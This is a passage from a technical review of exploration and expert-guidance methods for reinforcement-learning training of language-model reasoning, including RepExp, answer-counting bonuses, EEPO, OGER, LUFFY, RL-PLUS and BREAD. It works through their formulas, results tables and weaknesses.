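Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, λ is 1, and all nine past responses had the vector (1, 0). Each adds 1 to the top-left entry of Λ, which becomes 10, while the bottom-right entry stays at 1. The inverse has 0.1 and 1 in those places. A tenth response in the same direction gets a bonus of √0.1, or 0.32, and a response with the vector (0, 1) gets 1. One halfway between the two directions gets 0.74. (Vectors with equal bonuses lie on an ellipse, hence the name.)

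The bonus shrinks with repetition much as a margin of error does, even when the responses are only similar rather than identical. If a linear model predicts some quantity from φ, the bonus is large where past data leave that prediction uncertain.

For whole responses, Tuyls and colleagues leave out the square root, so the bonuses in the example become 0.1 and 1, but their ranking stays the same.

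### Choosing which responses to check

Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without training. They sampled 6,400 responses to each question, or 8,192 for AIME 2025, and chose which ones to send to the verifier. RepExp starts with a random response and repeatedly adds the one with the highest bonus given those already chosen, much like a simplified SpannerSampling. The baseline chooses at random, so if 63 of the 6,400 responses are correct, it needs 100 checks on average to find one.

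For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved the number of checks by more than 50% on GSM8K, MATH, a set of basic Python problems and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24. The benefit was largest on hard questions, reaching a factor of three on the hardest Game of 24 puzzles with Microsoft's Phi-4. The strongest models almost always benefited, but Qwen2.5-0.5B gained nothing or did worse. RepExp also failed to help when the pool of responses was sampled at a temperature of 1.5, probably because incoherent responses look novel too.

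Selection reduces the number of checks but not the computation, because the model still has to generate the whole pool. It is therefore of little use for mathematics problems whose answers are easy to check, but more useful when each check requires laboratory work. In a preliminary test on protein sequences, RepExp cut the average number of checks from 240 to 6.7, using a structure-prediction model's confidence in place of laboratory checks. In either case, selection cannot find a correct response if the pool doesn't contain one.

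A second version changes what the model writes. At each step, it adds an elliptical bonus to the raw scores of the candidate tokens, favouring those whose hidden states differ from the ones in earlier responses. It considers at most 128 likely tokens, which keeps out most nonsense. Tuyls and colleagues tested it only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 MATH questions that GPT-4o mini rarely solved. It solved fewer questions than ordinary sampling when the budget was small, but more once the budget exceeded about 512 to 640 samples. It needs at least one extra pass through the model per token.

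### The elliptical bonus in training

For training, RepExp adds the bonus to the verifier's reward in each GRPO group of eight rollouts:

$$r_i = R_i + \beta\,\varphi_i^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\varphi_i$$

Here β is a weight, unrelated to the KL coefficient, and Λ contains only the vectors from the current group. Including φᵢ among them keeps the bonus between 0 and 1. With β at 0.01, a wrong rollout can earn at most 0.01, so it can never outscore a correct one. Because Λ starts afresh for each group, the bonus measures variety within the group and does not depend on earlier attempts at the question.

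The small weight is misleading, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group where half the rollouts are correct, a difference of 0.5 in the bonus changes the advantage by only 0.01. In a group where all are correct, every reward is 1 plus a small bonus, and the advantage becomes

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\beta\,(b_i-\bar b)}{\beta\,\mathrm{std}(b)} = \frac{b_i-\bar b}{\mathrm{std}(b)}$$

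where b is the unweighted bonus. The weight cancels, and novelty alone produces advantages of about +1 and −1. The same would happen in a group where every rollout is wrong, and the policy would learn to be unusual as strongly as it normally learns to be right. Tuyls and colleagues turn the bonus off in all-wrong groups because they found that it hurt performance there.

The bonus therefore mostly affects questions the policy already solves reliably, where it favours unusual correct solutions over typical ones. It gives no signal on questions where every attempt fails.

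The training experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, three random seeds and up to 256 samples per test question. Plain GRPO raised pass@k for small k and lowered it for large k, as in earlier studies. RepExp matched or exceeded the starting model at large k and did slightly worse than GRPO at small k. On AIME 2024, 80 samples from the RepExp model solved as many problems as 256 from the GRPO model. Across AIME, MATH and GSM8K, RepExp needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer samples to match GRPO's pass@256.

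Tuyls and colleagues also compared RepExp with He and colleagues' "unlikeliness" reward for correct responses that the policy gives a low probability. RepExp was 2.1 to 4.1 times as sample-efficient at the largest budget, but slightly worse on AIME below 64 samples. The comparison isolates the two rewards, so it doesn't test He and colleagues' full recipe, which also had a strong KL penalty and extra updates per batch to protect pass@k.

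On MATH and GSM8K, the RepExp model's responses were less likely under the base model than GRPO's were. Tuyls and colleagues take this as a sign of discovery, but the measurement included wrong responses, and nonsense would also be unlikely under the base model. The pass@k curves are better evidence, because they show that the bonus prevented the usual loss of coverage up to 256 samples. It is unknown whether it would also do so at the 8,192 samples in Wu and colleagues' counts.

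Each training step took about 1.37 times as long as with GRPO, because computing the hidden states required a forward pass of the base model on every rollout. A run with a KL penalty would take no extra time, because it already requires that pass.

### Counting answers instead of texts

A bonus that acts mainly on solved questions could still help with unsolved ones if variety spreads between questions. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) showed that the loss of variety does spread. They counted the distinct final answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B gave to each training question during GRPO, and compared these counts with those from the same number of samples from the untrained models. The policy gave fewer distinct answers even to questions it had never solved, where the reward gave no direct signal. By the end of training, the policy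 had also solved fewer training questions than the untrained model did with the same number of samples.

A much simpler measure of novelty is how often the model has already given an answer. This is easy to count because the untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even with a large number of samples.

Their historical bonus uses N(x, a), the number of times that training has produced answer a to question x:

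$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

The bonus shrinks as an answer recurs, from 1 for the first visit to 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. Theorists call this an upper confidence bound (UCB) bonus. To stop the policy from earning it by just writing a different number at the end, Song and colleagues exclude the final answer's tokens from the update, so only the reasoning before it changes.

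Used alone, this bonus led the policy to solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve test scores. At the end of training, single-attempt accuracy was 1 to 2 points above GRPO's for Llama and slightly below it for Qwen. Song and colleagues suspect the cause is repeated visits to wrong answers. Retrying makes sense when rewards are random, as with a slot machine, but a verifier's verdict on an answer never changes, and the bonus is still 0.5 the fourth time the policy gives the same wrong answer.

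They therefore tried subtracting a baseline, which in UCB-Con is a constant. With a constant of 0.5, answers seen fewer than four times get a positive signal and those seen more than four times get a negative one. On the easier training set they used a constant of 1, so the bonus could only penalize repetition. As they note, a constant shouldn't change the average update, so its benefit must come from the effects of finite sampling or from an accompanying rule that sets the bonus to zero when every rollout in a group is correct. Without this rule, the penalty would push down a correct answer just for being familiar.

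Another method, Batch, does not use history. It penalises each rollout by the number of other rollouts in the group that give the same answer, divided by the group size. If five out of eight rollouts give the same answer, each gets −0.5, because four others agree with it, and a rollout with a unique answer gets 0. Rewarding unique answers instead of penalising repeated ones brought no meaningful improvement.

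Song and colleagues add the bonus to the advantage after GRPO's normalisation, so its weight (0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen) doesn't cancel. With eight rollouts, a wrong answer in a group that contains a correct one has an advantage of −0.38 or lower, so even the maximum bonus of 0.2 leaves it negative. The bonus can give a wrong answer a positive advantage only when no rollout is correct, and in that case GRPO alone provides no learning signal. This may be why they can leave the bonus on in all-wrong groups, while Tuyls and colleagues had to turn theirs off.

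The table shows pass@32 as a percentage, averaged over MATH-500, AMC and two years of AIME, first at the best checkpoint and then at the end of training.

| Model and training set | GRPO, best / final | UCB-Con, best / final | Batch, best / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 46.5 / 39.5 | 47.3 / 41.7 | 46.7 / 42.6 |
| Llama, DAPO questions | 47.4 / 36.2 | 44.8 / 39.3 | 46.9 / 41.0 |
| Qwen, MATH | 63.4 / 59.3 | 63.6 / 57.8 | 62.9 / 61.0 |
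| Qwen, DAPO questions | 62.7 / 58.0 | 64.2 / 58.9 | 63.1 / 59.4 |

At the end of training, Batch beat GRPO by 1.4 to 4.8 points. At their best checkpoints the two were within half a point, so Batch mainly reduced the decline from training too long, and stopping GRPO early would have worked about as well. The evidence for UCB-Con is stronger on single-attempt accuracy, where its best checkpoints beat GRPO's by 1.0 to 2.5 points. These evaluations used only 32 samples per question, so they don't show how the models perform with larger sampling budgets.

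A policy could also earn either bonus while exploring little. It could earn the historical bonus by giving the same rare answer in all eight rollouts, or the Batch bonus by cycling through the same eight wrong answers forever. Song and colleagues describe these as theoretical extremes. In their runs, Batch raised the number of distinct answers per group on unsolved questions from 4.8 to 5.4, while UCB-Con barely changed it.

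### Forgetting what was just sampled

*EEPO* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) encourages novelty without a bonus. It samples half of a group's rollouts from the policy, then takes one gradient step that makes a copy of the policy less likely to produce them. The altered copy generates the other half. EEPO then discards the copy and trains the original policy on all the rollouts, using GRPO with the ordinary reward.

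The forgetting step uses the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of a sampled token. Its gradient with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 at p = 0.9 and about 1 at p = 0.01. The step therefore suppresses likely tokens much more than rare ones. An entropy gate allows forgetting only when the average token entropy over the last three steps falls below 0.3.

Training still rewards correct answers because the reward doesn't change. But the importance ratio gives little weight to tokens that are much more likely under the altered copy than under the policy, so the policy learns less from the copy's successes as the two models diverge.

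EEPO raised average accuracy over GRPO from 21.0% to 26.1% on Qwen2.5-3B, from 17.6% to 23.4% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and from 34.7% to 38.3% on Qwen3-8B-Base. It took about as long to train as GRPO. The baselines were harder to tune, and raising the sampling temperature from 1.2 to 1.5 sharply reduced accuracy.

The scores come from one greedy answer per question on small benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-3B, about 70% of the average gain comes from AMC 2023, where the difference is about six of 40 problems. Chen and colleagues also report better pass@k than GRPO on that benchmark. They don't test the method without its entropy gate, so it is unclear how much stability depends on the gate.

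### Differing from a teacher

OGER, which Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) present in *OGER*, measures novelty against solutions from outside the policy. They collected correct solutions to 45,000 problems from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.5 Air. During training, a separate embedding model turns each rollout and each teacher solution into a vector. The divergence D of a rollout is 1 minus its average cosine similarity to the teachers' solutions to the same problem, and its exploration reward is

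$$D\cdot e^{-H_{\text{last}}}\cdot R$$

where H_last is the policy's entropy at the last token and R is the verifier's verdict. A correct rollout with an average similarity of 0.8 and no uncertainty at the end earns 1.2 instead of 1. An even choice between two last tokens would halve the extra 0.2. A wrong rollout earns nothing, however original it is.

OGER also replaces one of the eight rollouts, the one most similar to the teachers', with a teacher solution. Any improvement could come from the reward or from the added data, so Ma and colleagues tested the method with parts removed to separate the two. The scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are an average over six mathematics benchmarks and a combined score for general questions.

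| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 |
| OGER without the exploration reward | 49.0 |
| OGER without the entropy factor | 50.9 |
| OGER | 52.0 |
| OGER with two teacher solutions per group | 50.1 |
| OGER with three teacher solutions per group | 49.4 |

Teacher data account for 9.9 of the 12.9 points gained over GRPO, and the exploration reward for the other 3.0. The full method used 1,344 GPU-hours, compared with 600 for GRPO. On AIME, it had higher pass@k than GRPO at every k up to 256, but so did its reduced variants, so the reward can't be the only cause of the wider coverage.

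Two details make the reward hard to interpret. The embedding model, bge-large-en-v1.5, reads at most 512 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1's solutions average about 4,000, so D compares only their openings unless the code splits the texts. The formula also gives teacher solutions no exploration reward. When all seven of the policy's own rollouts are correct, the teacher's solution therefore has the lowest reward in the group and a negative advantage, and training pushes the policy away from it. That may be useful once the policy can solve a problem by itself, but Ma and colleagues don't examine it.

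### Moving outward in steps

Because a bonus can score only sampled responses, it has to reach a rare solution by way of less rare ones.

Suppose a solution needs an unusual approach, which the policy tries in one of every 1,000 rollouts, and then an unusual calculation, which it gets right in one of every 1,000 attempts. The full solution has a probability of one in a million per rollout. A set of 320 rollouts has about a 0.03% chance of containing the full solution, but a 27% chance of containing the approach. If a bonus made the approach appear in one rollout out of ten, another 320 rollouts would have a 3% chance of containing the full solution. The bonus can do this only if it rewards the approach while the answer is still wrong.

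OGER rewards only correct rollouts, and RepExp turns its bonus off when a group has no success, so neither can reinforce a new approach on an unsolved question. The answer-counting bonus can, if the approach leads to a new wrong answer. EEPO may sample the approach more often for half a group, but it doesn't reinforce it. If the solution has to be found all at once, with no recognisable intermediate step, none of these methods has anything to reward.

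Song and colleagues' theory reaches a similar conclusion. They model each chain of reasoning as a separate option and let p be the share of chains that lead to the best answer. If trying one chain reveals nothing about the others, any learner needs on the order of 1/p attempts, no matter how few distinct answers there are. If seeing an answer lets the learner rule out other chains that lead to it, the expected number of attempts falls in proportion to the share of chains that remain. Even with 90% of all chains ruled out, finding a one-in-a-million solution could still take up to 100,000 attempts. A small set of answers therefore helps only if the policy generalises well from one chain of reasoning to another.

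They also tried the bonuses on 996 questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. UCB-Con and Batch solved more of these during training than GRPO did, and by a wider margin than on the easier sets, but none of the methods meaningfully improved results on the test benchmarks. Some of the new successes may have been lucky guesses by a policy trying a few dozen candidate answers.

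## Whole expert solutions mixed into training: LUFFY

On a question that the policy never solves, an exploration bonus has little or nothing to reward. If a stronger model has already solved the question, the trainer can skip the search and put that model's solution into the GRPO group. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, call their version of this idea LUFFY. For each training question, the policy samples seven rollouts, and a solution by DeepSeek-R1 takes the eighth place. (OGER fills one of its eight places in the same way.)

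### One expert solution among eight

Suppose all seven of the policy's rollouts fail. Without the expert solution, every advantage would be zero. With it, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the expert solution gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. As the policy starts to succeed by itself, the expert's advantage shrinks:

| Policy's successes out of 7 | Advantage of the expert solution | Advantage of each failure | Expert's share of the positive advantage |
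|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 100% |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 50% |
| 3 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 25% |
| 6 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 14% |
| 7 | 0 | none | none |

In their experiments, Yan and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation. If all of the policy's own attempts fail, the expert solution's advantage is then +0.875 and each failed attempt's is −0.125. The expert solution's advantage falls by 0.125 for each of the policy's attempts that succeeds.

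A correct rollout always has the same advantage as the expert solution. As more rollouts succeed, the expert's influence falls because it is shared with them and because the advantage gets smaller. Yan and colleagues describe this loosely as the policy's own rollouts taking precedence. The expert's influence falls more slowly than the table suggests, because every token counts equally in the loss. A 4,000-token expert solution therefore has four times the influence of a 1,000-token rollout with the same advantage.

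### Why the exact correction is unusable

The policy didn't write the expert solution, so an exact correction would weight it by the importance ratio of the whole text. For a long text, this ratio is too small or too large to be useful. If the policy gives each token 0.9 times the probability that the expert does, the ratio for 1,000 tokens is 0.9^{1000}, or about 10^{−46}. At 1.1 times the probability, it is about 10^{41}.

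The ratio can be correct on average and still have an enormous variance. Suppose that at every step the expert chooses between two words with equal probability, while the policy chooses between them 60/40. The average ratio is 1. *RL-PLUS* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows in its appendix that the variance equals the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. For a single word the variance is 0.04, but for 1,000 words it is 1.04^{1000} − 1, or about 10^{17}. A trainer would need about that many solutions to get a usable average.

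GRPO avoids the multiplication by giving each token its own ratio. This introduces bias, because a per-token ratio corrects only for the choice of the next token and assumes the policy would have reached the same point in the text. That assumption is nearly true when the text comes from the policy of a few steps ago, but not when it comes from a much stronger model.

Even a per-token ratio requires the expert's probabilities, which trainers usually don't have. Public datasets contain DeepSeek-R1's solutions without them, and two models may split the same text into different tokens. Yan and colleagues therefore set the expert's probability to 1 for every token, which turns the ratio into the policy's own probability π. (They also drop clipping for the expert's tokens. It would have had no effect, since the ratio can't exceed 1 and the expert's advantage is never negative.)

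This adds a second bias. If DeepSeek-R1 chose a token with probability 0.5, the true ratio is 2π, so the update gives that token half its proper weight. Steps where the expert had several good options lose the most weight.

More fundamentally, the update no longer estimates the one that on-policy training would have made. Like supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it imitates the expert, but it raises the average probability of the expert's next token, whereas SFT raises the average logarithm of that probability. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOER* that the off-policy losses in this line of work are all essentially softened versions of SFT.

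Yan and colleagues prove that their weighted update converges to a stationary point, but the guarantee is weak. The theorem requires the weights to stay above a fixed minimum, and its bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to the largest weight divided by the smallest. With the expert's probability set to 1, a single token to which the policy assigns a one-in-a-million probability can multiply that bound by a million. The proof also treats the weight as unrelated to the gradient it multiplies.

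### Policy shaping

Mixing in expert solutions this way, which Yan and colleagues call mixed-policy GRPO, made entropy collapse faster than in ordinary on-policy training. This happens because the upward push on an expert token's raw score is the advantage times π(1 − π), where π is the token's probability under the policy. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.09 for a token with probability 0.9 but only 0.0099 for one with probability 0.01. The update therefore mostly reinforces expert tokens to which the policy already assigns high probability, and this lowers entropy by the covariance formula given earlier. It barely raises the probability of unfamiliar tokens, from which the policy has the most to learn.

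LUFFY's remedy is to pass the ratio through a shaping function before multiplying it by the advantage:

$$f(x)=\frac{x}{x+\gamma},\qquad f'(x)=\frac{\gamma}{(x+\gamma)^2},\qquad \gamma=0.1$$

The derivative f′ multiplies the old gradient. It is 0.1/0.11², or about 8.3, for a token with probability 0.01, and 0.1 for one with probability 0.9. The table compares the resulting push on the raw score with that of SFT, for an advantage of 1.

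| Token's probability | Mixed-policy GRPO | With shaping (LUFFY) | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.082 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.1 |

Without shaping, the token at probability 0.9 gets nine times the push of the token at 0.01. With LUFFY's shaping, it gets a ninth of the other token's push, almost the same ratio as in SFT.

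SFT pushes hardest on the tokens least likely under the policy, while LUFFY's push is strongest at a probability of about 8% and shrinks toward zero below that. If each token had its own independent score and both methods took steps of the same size, LUFFY would take about six times as long as SFT to raise a token from 1% to 10%, and nearly 9,000 times as long to raise one from one in a million to 10%. The gap is probably smaller in a real network, where training on other tokens can also raise a rare one. Still, LUFFY is much better suited to solutions that are rare because they contain many slightly unusual tokens than to those that depend on a single idea the policy almost never produces.

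### What LUFFY gained

The training set contained 45,000 mathematics questions from the public dataset OpenR1-Math-220k. Each came with a DeepSeek-R1 solution of at most 8,192 tokens whose final answer had passed a check. The main base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Yan and colleagues compared LUFFY with three other ways of using the same solutions, and with on-policy training on the same questions using a variant of GRPO without standard-deviation normalization. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, which are outside the training domain.

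| Method | Mathematics | Outside mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.0 | 15.4 | none |
| On-policy GRPO | 45.5 | 57.3 | not given |
| SFT | 44.1 | 47.5 | 192 |
| GRPO with an added SFT loss | 40.1 | 46.0 | 1,064 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 48.2 | 44.8 | 1,040 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 616 |
| LUFFY, trained for longer | 50.4 | 61.8 | 1,040 |

The abstract reports gains of 6.4 points in mathematics and 6.2 outside it, but these are over models that other teams trained on different data. Compared with on-policy GRPO trained on the same questions, LUFFY gains 4.6 points in mathematics and 0.5 outside it. The longer run has a clear lead outside mathematics, most of it from GPQA.

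LUFFY's advantage over SFT is more impressive. After SFT on the expert solutions, the model scored about 10 points lower outside mathematics than after on-policy training, and later reinforcement learning didn't recover the loss. LUFFY used the same solutions without that loss. It also needed 41% fewer GPU-hours than SFT followed by GRPO, mainly because SFT taught the model to write very long responses, which slowed the rollouts.

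LUFFY also beat on-policy training on three other models, by 8.0 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 5.5 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 3.6 on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The LLaMA model averaged 13.2%, below the 17.1% of Meta's instruction-tuned version.

In the ablations, adding expert solutions was not enough to improve on on-policy training. Mixed-policy GRPO without shaping scored 44.4, slightly below the on-policy score. Shaping raised this to 47.8, and removing the clipping from the policy's own rollouts raised it to 50.1. Neither change helped on-policy training, which fell to 42.0 with shaping and 44.9 without clipping, so the gains also depended on the expert data.

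Some of the lead may come from luck or tuning. Yan and colleagues tried five values of γ and kept the one with the best accuracy, 50.1, which is the paper's main result. Their significance test resamples the results to estimate sampling noise, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs.

Entropy under on-policy training was close to zero after about 200 steps, while LUFFY's stayed higher throughout and sometimes rose. LUFFY's accuracy on the training questions dipped at first, as its responses grew towards the length of the expert's, but later overtook the on-policy run's.

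Yan and colleagues addressed silent groups directly in one experiment. They trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on an easier and a harder set of questions, sorted by the length of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On-policy training worked on the easier set, but its reward collapsed to zero on the harder one. LUFFY's reward rose steadily on both.

A lack of successes can't fully explain the collapse, because groups in which every attempt fails should by themselves leave the policy unchanged. Yan and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero but kept an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01. When most groups fail completely, that bonus is almost the only thing still changing the policy, and earlier experiments with entropy bonuses ended in gibberish. Without the bonus, on-policy training might have stalled on the harder set instead of collapsing. LUFFY would still have had an advantage, because it had expert solutions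 to learn from.

### RL-PLUS and a different denominator

Dong and colleagues used LUFFY's training set and also replaced one of the eight rollouts with an expert solution, but they weighted it differently. They call the method RL-PLUS. For each expert token, the weight is

$$r^m=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta}{\pi_\omega+\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

where π_θ is the current policy's probability, π_ω is the expert's and π_old is that of the policy just before the update. This is a form of multiple importance sampling, a technique for combining samples from several sources. Since π_old is close to π_θ, the weight can't rise much above 2, however different the expert is, so its variance stays small. The standard version is unbiased if the samples really come from both sources. Here they all come from the expert, and some bias remains. Dong and colleagues prove that it is bounded, whereas dividing by π_old alone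 can produce an unlimited bias.

The expert's probability is still unknown. They estimate it as the average of π_old and a uniform distribution, arguing that this is the best guess if the two are equally plausible. Their appendix assumes, for convenience, that the uniform distribution equals 1 everywhere. At the first update, the weight then simplifies to 4π/(1 + 3π), which is 0.039 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.97 for one with probability 0.9.

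The weight depends heavily on that assumption. A uniform distribution over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives each token a probability of 1/150,000, not 1. With that value, the weight would be about 1.33 for all but the rarest tokens, and the update would behave much like SFT.

RL-PLUS also multiplies the advantage of each expert token by (1 − π)^{0.5}, which Dong and colleagues call an exploration-based advantage. The factor is 0.995 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.32 for one with probability 0.9, so it shrinks the advantage of familiar tokens and leaves that of unfamiliar ones almost unchanged. With both changes, the push is 0.038 at a probability of 0.01, 0.28 at 0.5 and 0.031 at 0.9. A one-in-a-million token gets 0.000004, even less than under LUFFY.

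The ablations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B compare several treatments of the same expert data:

| Weight given to expert tokens | Average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Policy's probability divided by its own earlier probability | 41.7 |
| Expert's probability set to 1 | 44.6 |
| Expert's probability estimated | 47.5 |
| Multiple importance sampling | 50.9 |
| Multiple importance sampling and exploration-based advantage (RL-PLUS) | 53.4 |

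The result in the second row is close to the 44.4 that Yan and colleagues measured for mixed-policy GRPO. Both are slightly below the 45.5 for on-policy training.

Another row in the paper's ablation, the 45.5 for RL-PLUS without multiple importance sampling, is misleading because its scores on all six benchmarks are identical to those of plain GRPO. It therefore shows the effect of removing the expert data altogether. The scores for SFT, GRPO and SFT followed by GRPO also match LUFFY's published figures to the decimal, so Dong and colleagues probably copied them instead of retraining the models.

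Dong and colleagues report that adding expert data directly makes entropy explode and the output become chaotic, while Yan and colleagues report that entropy collapses. The choice of denominator in the ratio may explain both results. If the trainer treats the expert solution as one of the policy's own rollouts, as in the first row of the table, the ratio starts at 1 and the push is 1 − π, the same as in SFT. This push is strongest on the least likely tokens, which raises entropy. If the expert's probability is set to 1, the push is π(1 − π), which favours likely tokens and lowers entropy.

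The evidence on coverage is better for RL-PLUS than for LUFFY, for which Yan and colleagues report nothing beyond pass@8. Dong and colleagues drew up to 128 samples per question on AIME, AMC, MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems. GRPO's curves converged with the base model's and sometimes fell below them. RL-PLUS stayed ahead of both, although its scores on AMC and MATH-500 were near 100%, which left little room for a difference. The curves don't include a model trained by SFT on the same solutions. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model widens coverage by itself, so the expert data could account for the whole effect.

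Outside mathematics, RL-PLUS averaged 48.8 on three programming and three question-answering tests, compared with 44.9 for GRPO. LUFFY averaged 38.9 on the same six.

### A second look at LUFFY

Zhong and colleagues trained LUFFY again as a baseline for their own method, which gives the model only the opening of an expert solution. Their mathematics averages were close to the published ones:

| Base model | LUFFY, as published | LUFFY, trained again |
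|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.7 | 41.5 |

The basic result therefore holds up, but LUFFY's lead over simpler methods on the main model doesn't look secure. At 48.4, LUFFY is only 0.2 points ahead of SFT followed by GRPO, and outside mathematics it ties with plain GRPO at 57.3. These baseline scores are again the same as those in the LUFFY paper, so the comparison is between a new run of LUFFY and old runs of the other methods. Zhong and colleagues also stood to benefit from a low LUFFY score, though their own method scored just 49.1. Differences of a point or two between these methods are probably within the variation between runs.

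LUFFY's worst results came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct outside mathematics. The model scored 2.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 1.0% on GPQA, far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Yet it scored 60.7% on the harder MMLU-Pro, the highest of the three methods compared. These results suggest that on the first two benchmarks the model had stopped writing its answers in a form the grader could read. That would be a failure to follow instructions rather than a loss of knowledge, but it would still make the model unusable for those tasks.

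Zhong and colleagues also found LUFFY unstable late in training, which they attribute to the missing clipping on the policy's own rollouts. Restoring the clipping and capping the influence of rare expert tokens made entropy and response length fluctuate less, but the mathematics average barely changed, from 48.4 to 48.6. In the original ablation, removing the clipping had added 2.3 points. Zhong and colleagues also call the entropy collapse of mixed-policy GRPO a key problem of the framework, but they cite the LUFFY paper for it, so their statement isn't independent confirmation.

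### Discovery or distillation

On questions the model fails to solve, LUFFY's training signal comes from DeepSeek-R1, and the trained model's responses resemble its teacher's. Yan and colleagues compared responses to 1,000 held-out questions with DeepSeek-R1's, using BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. LUFFY scored 44.8, much closer to the 57.5 of SFT, which trains the model to copy the teacher, than to the 8.8 of ordinary on-policy reinforcement learning.

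LUFFY doesn't copy everything from the teacher, however. Its responses averaged 2,832 tokens, compared with 4,646 after SFT, and the difference was especially clear in wrong answers, where the SFT model often rambled. LUFFY's pass@8 on AIME 2024 and AMC also improved as the sampling temperature rose to 1.0, while the SFT model's got worse. Reinforcement learning on the policy's own rollouts seems to have kept the parts of the teacher's style that led to correct answers and discarded some of the rest.

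An experiment by Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Like Humans*, separates the teacher's contribution to coverage from its effect on accuracy. They replaced some of Qwen2.5-7B's rollouts with expert solutions and treated these as the policy's own, without any correction. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 66.0%, below both plain reinforcement learning (72.4%) and the base model (69.4%). But given 32 attempts per question, the same model solved more than either:

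| Benchmark, pass@32 | Base model | Plain GRPO | Expert solutions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 93.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 92.5 |
| Minerva | 49.6 | 49.3 | 51.5 |

The gain on AIME 2025 is only three questions out of 30, but there were gains on all four benchmarks. Expert data can evidently widen coverage even when a crude update makes the model less reliable. Throughout training, the expert solutions had a higher perplexity under the policy than its own responses, so they were text it was unlikely to generate.

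These methods probably add solutions that the base model would rarely find. Calling this discovery would require stronger evidence, such as held-out problems that the trained model solves but that both the base model and the teacher fail even with many attempts. None of these papers reports such a test. The training set couldn't provide one either, because Yan and colleagues kept only questions for which DeepSeek-R1 had produced a correct answer. If no available source has solved a question, LUFFY has no expert solution to add, so any success must come from the policy's own sampling.

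## Expert prefixes, hints and short corrections

LUFFY trains the policy on complete expert solutions, including steps the policy could have managed by itself. Part of the solution would often be enough. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the policy gets each one right with probability 0.2. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If an expert supplies the first eight steps, the policy has only two left and its chance rises to 0.2², or 4%. More than a quarter of groups of eight rollouts would then contain at least one success.

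The trainer can then work backwards. Once the policy does the last two steps reliably, the trainer supplies seven steps instead of eight, then six. The policy needs about five attempts to get each new step right. If one success were enough to learn a step, the policy could learn the whole solution from about 50 attempts instead of ten million.

Gradually shortening the expert prefix works only if the difficulty comes from many moderately hard steps. If the problem depends on a single idea that the policy finds about once in a million attempts, the policy's chance of solving it drops back to about one in a million as soon as the prefix no longer contains that idea.

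### How BREAD picks the branching point

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BREAD*, let the policy's failures determine how much of an expert solution it sees. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. Sample eight rollouts without help. If any of them is correct, use the group for an ordinary GRPO update.
2. If all eight fail, divide the expert solution into ten roughly equal parts, add the first five to the question, and sample eight new rollouts.
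3. If these all fail, lengthen the prefix. If they all succeed, shorten it. Each change halves the range of lengths still under consideration.
4. Stop when a group contains both successes and failures, and update on that group.

The search needs at most three or four extra groups. It stops at the first mixed group, so it doesn't always find the shortest useful prefix. If a prefix containing half the solution gives one success in eight attempts, the policy trains on that group, even when a tenth of the solution would have been enough.

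The prefix is part of the prompt, and the loss covers only what the policy writes after it. Those tokens come from the current policy, so their importance ratios start at 1, which avoids the huge variance of training on whole expert solutions. The policy also doesn't have to imitate the expert's wording, and such imitation can seriously harm a small model. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with solutions from a Gemini reasoning model, its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 42.6% on MATH and from 25.8% to 17.7% on GPQA.

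### A random walk with a head start

A toy model shows how large the saving can be. An expert travels from position 0 to position K in T jumps, each at least two places long. The student can move only one place at a time, left or right at random, and earns a reward only if it reaches K within L moves. Imitating the expert teaches the student nothing, because it can't make the expert's jumps. Reinforcement learning alone rarely sees a reward, since

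$$P(\text{student reaches } K \text{ within } L \text{ moves}) \le 2e^{-K^2/(2L)}$$

With K = 1,000 and L = 10,000, this is about 4 × 10^{−22}.

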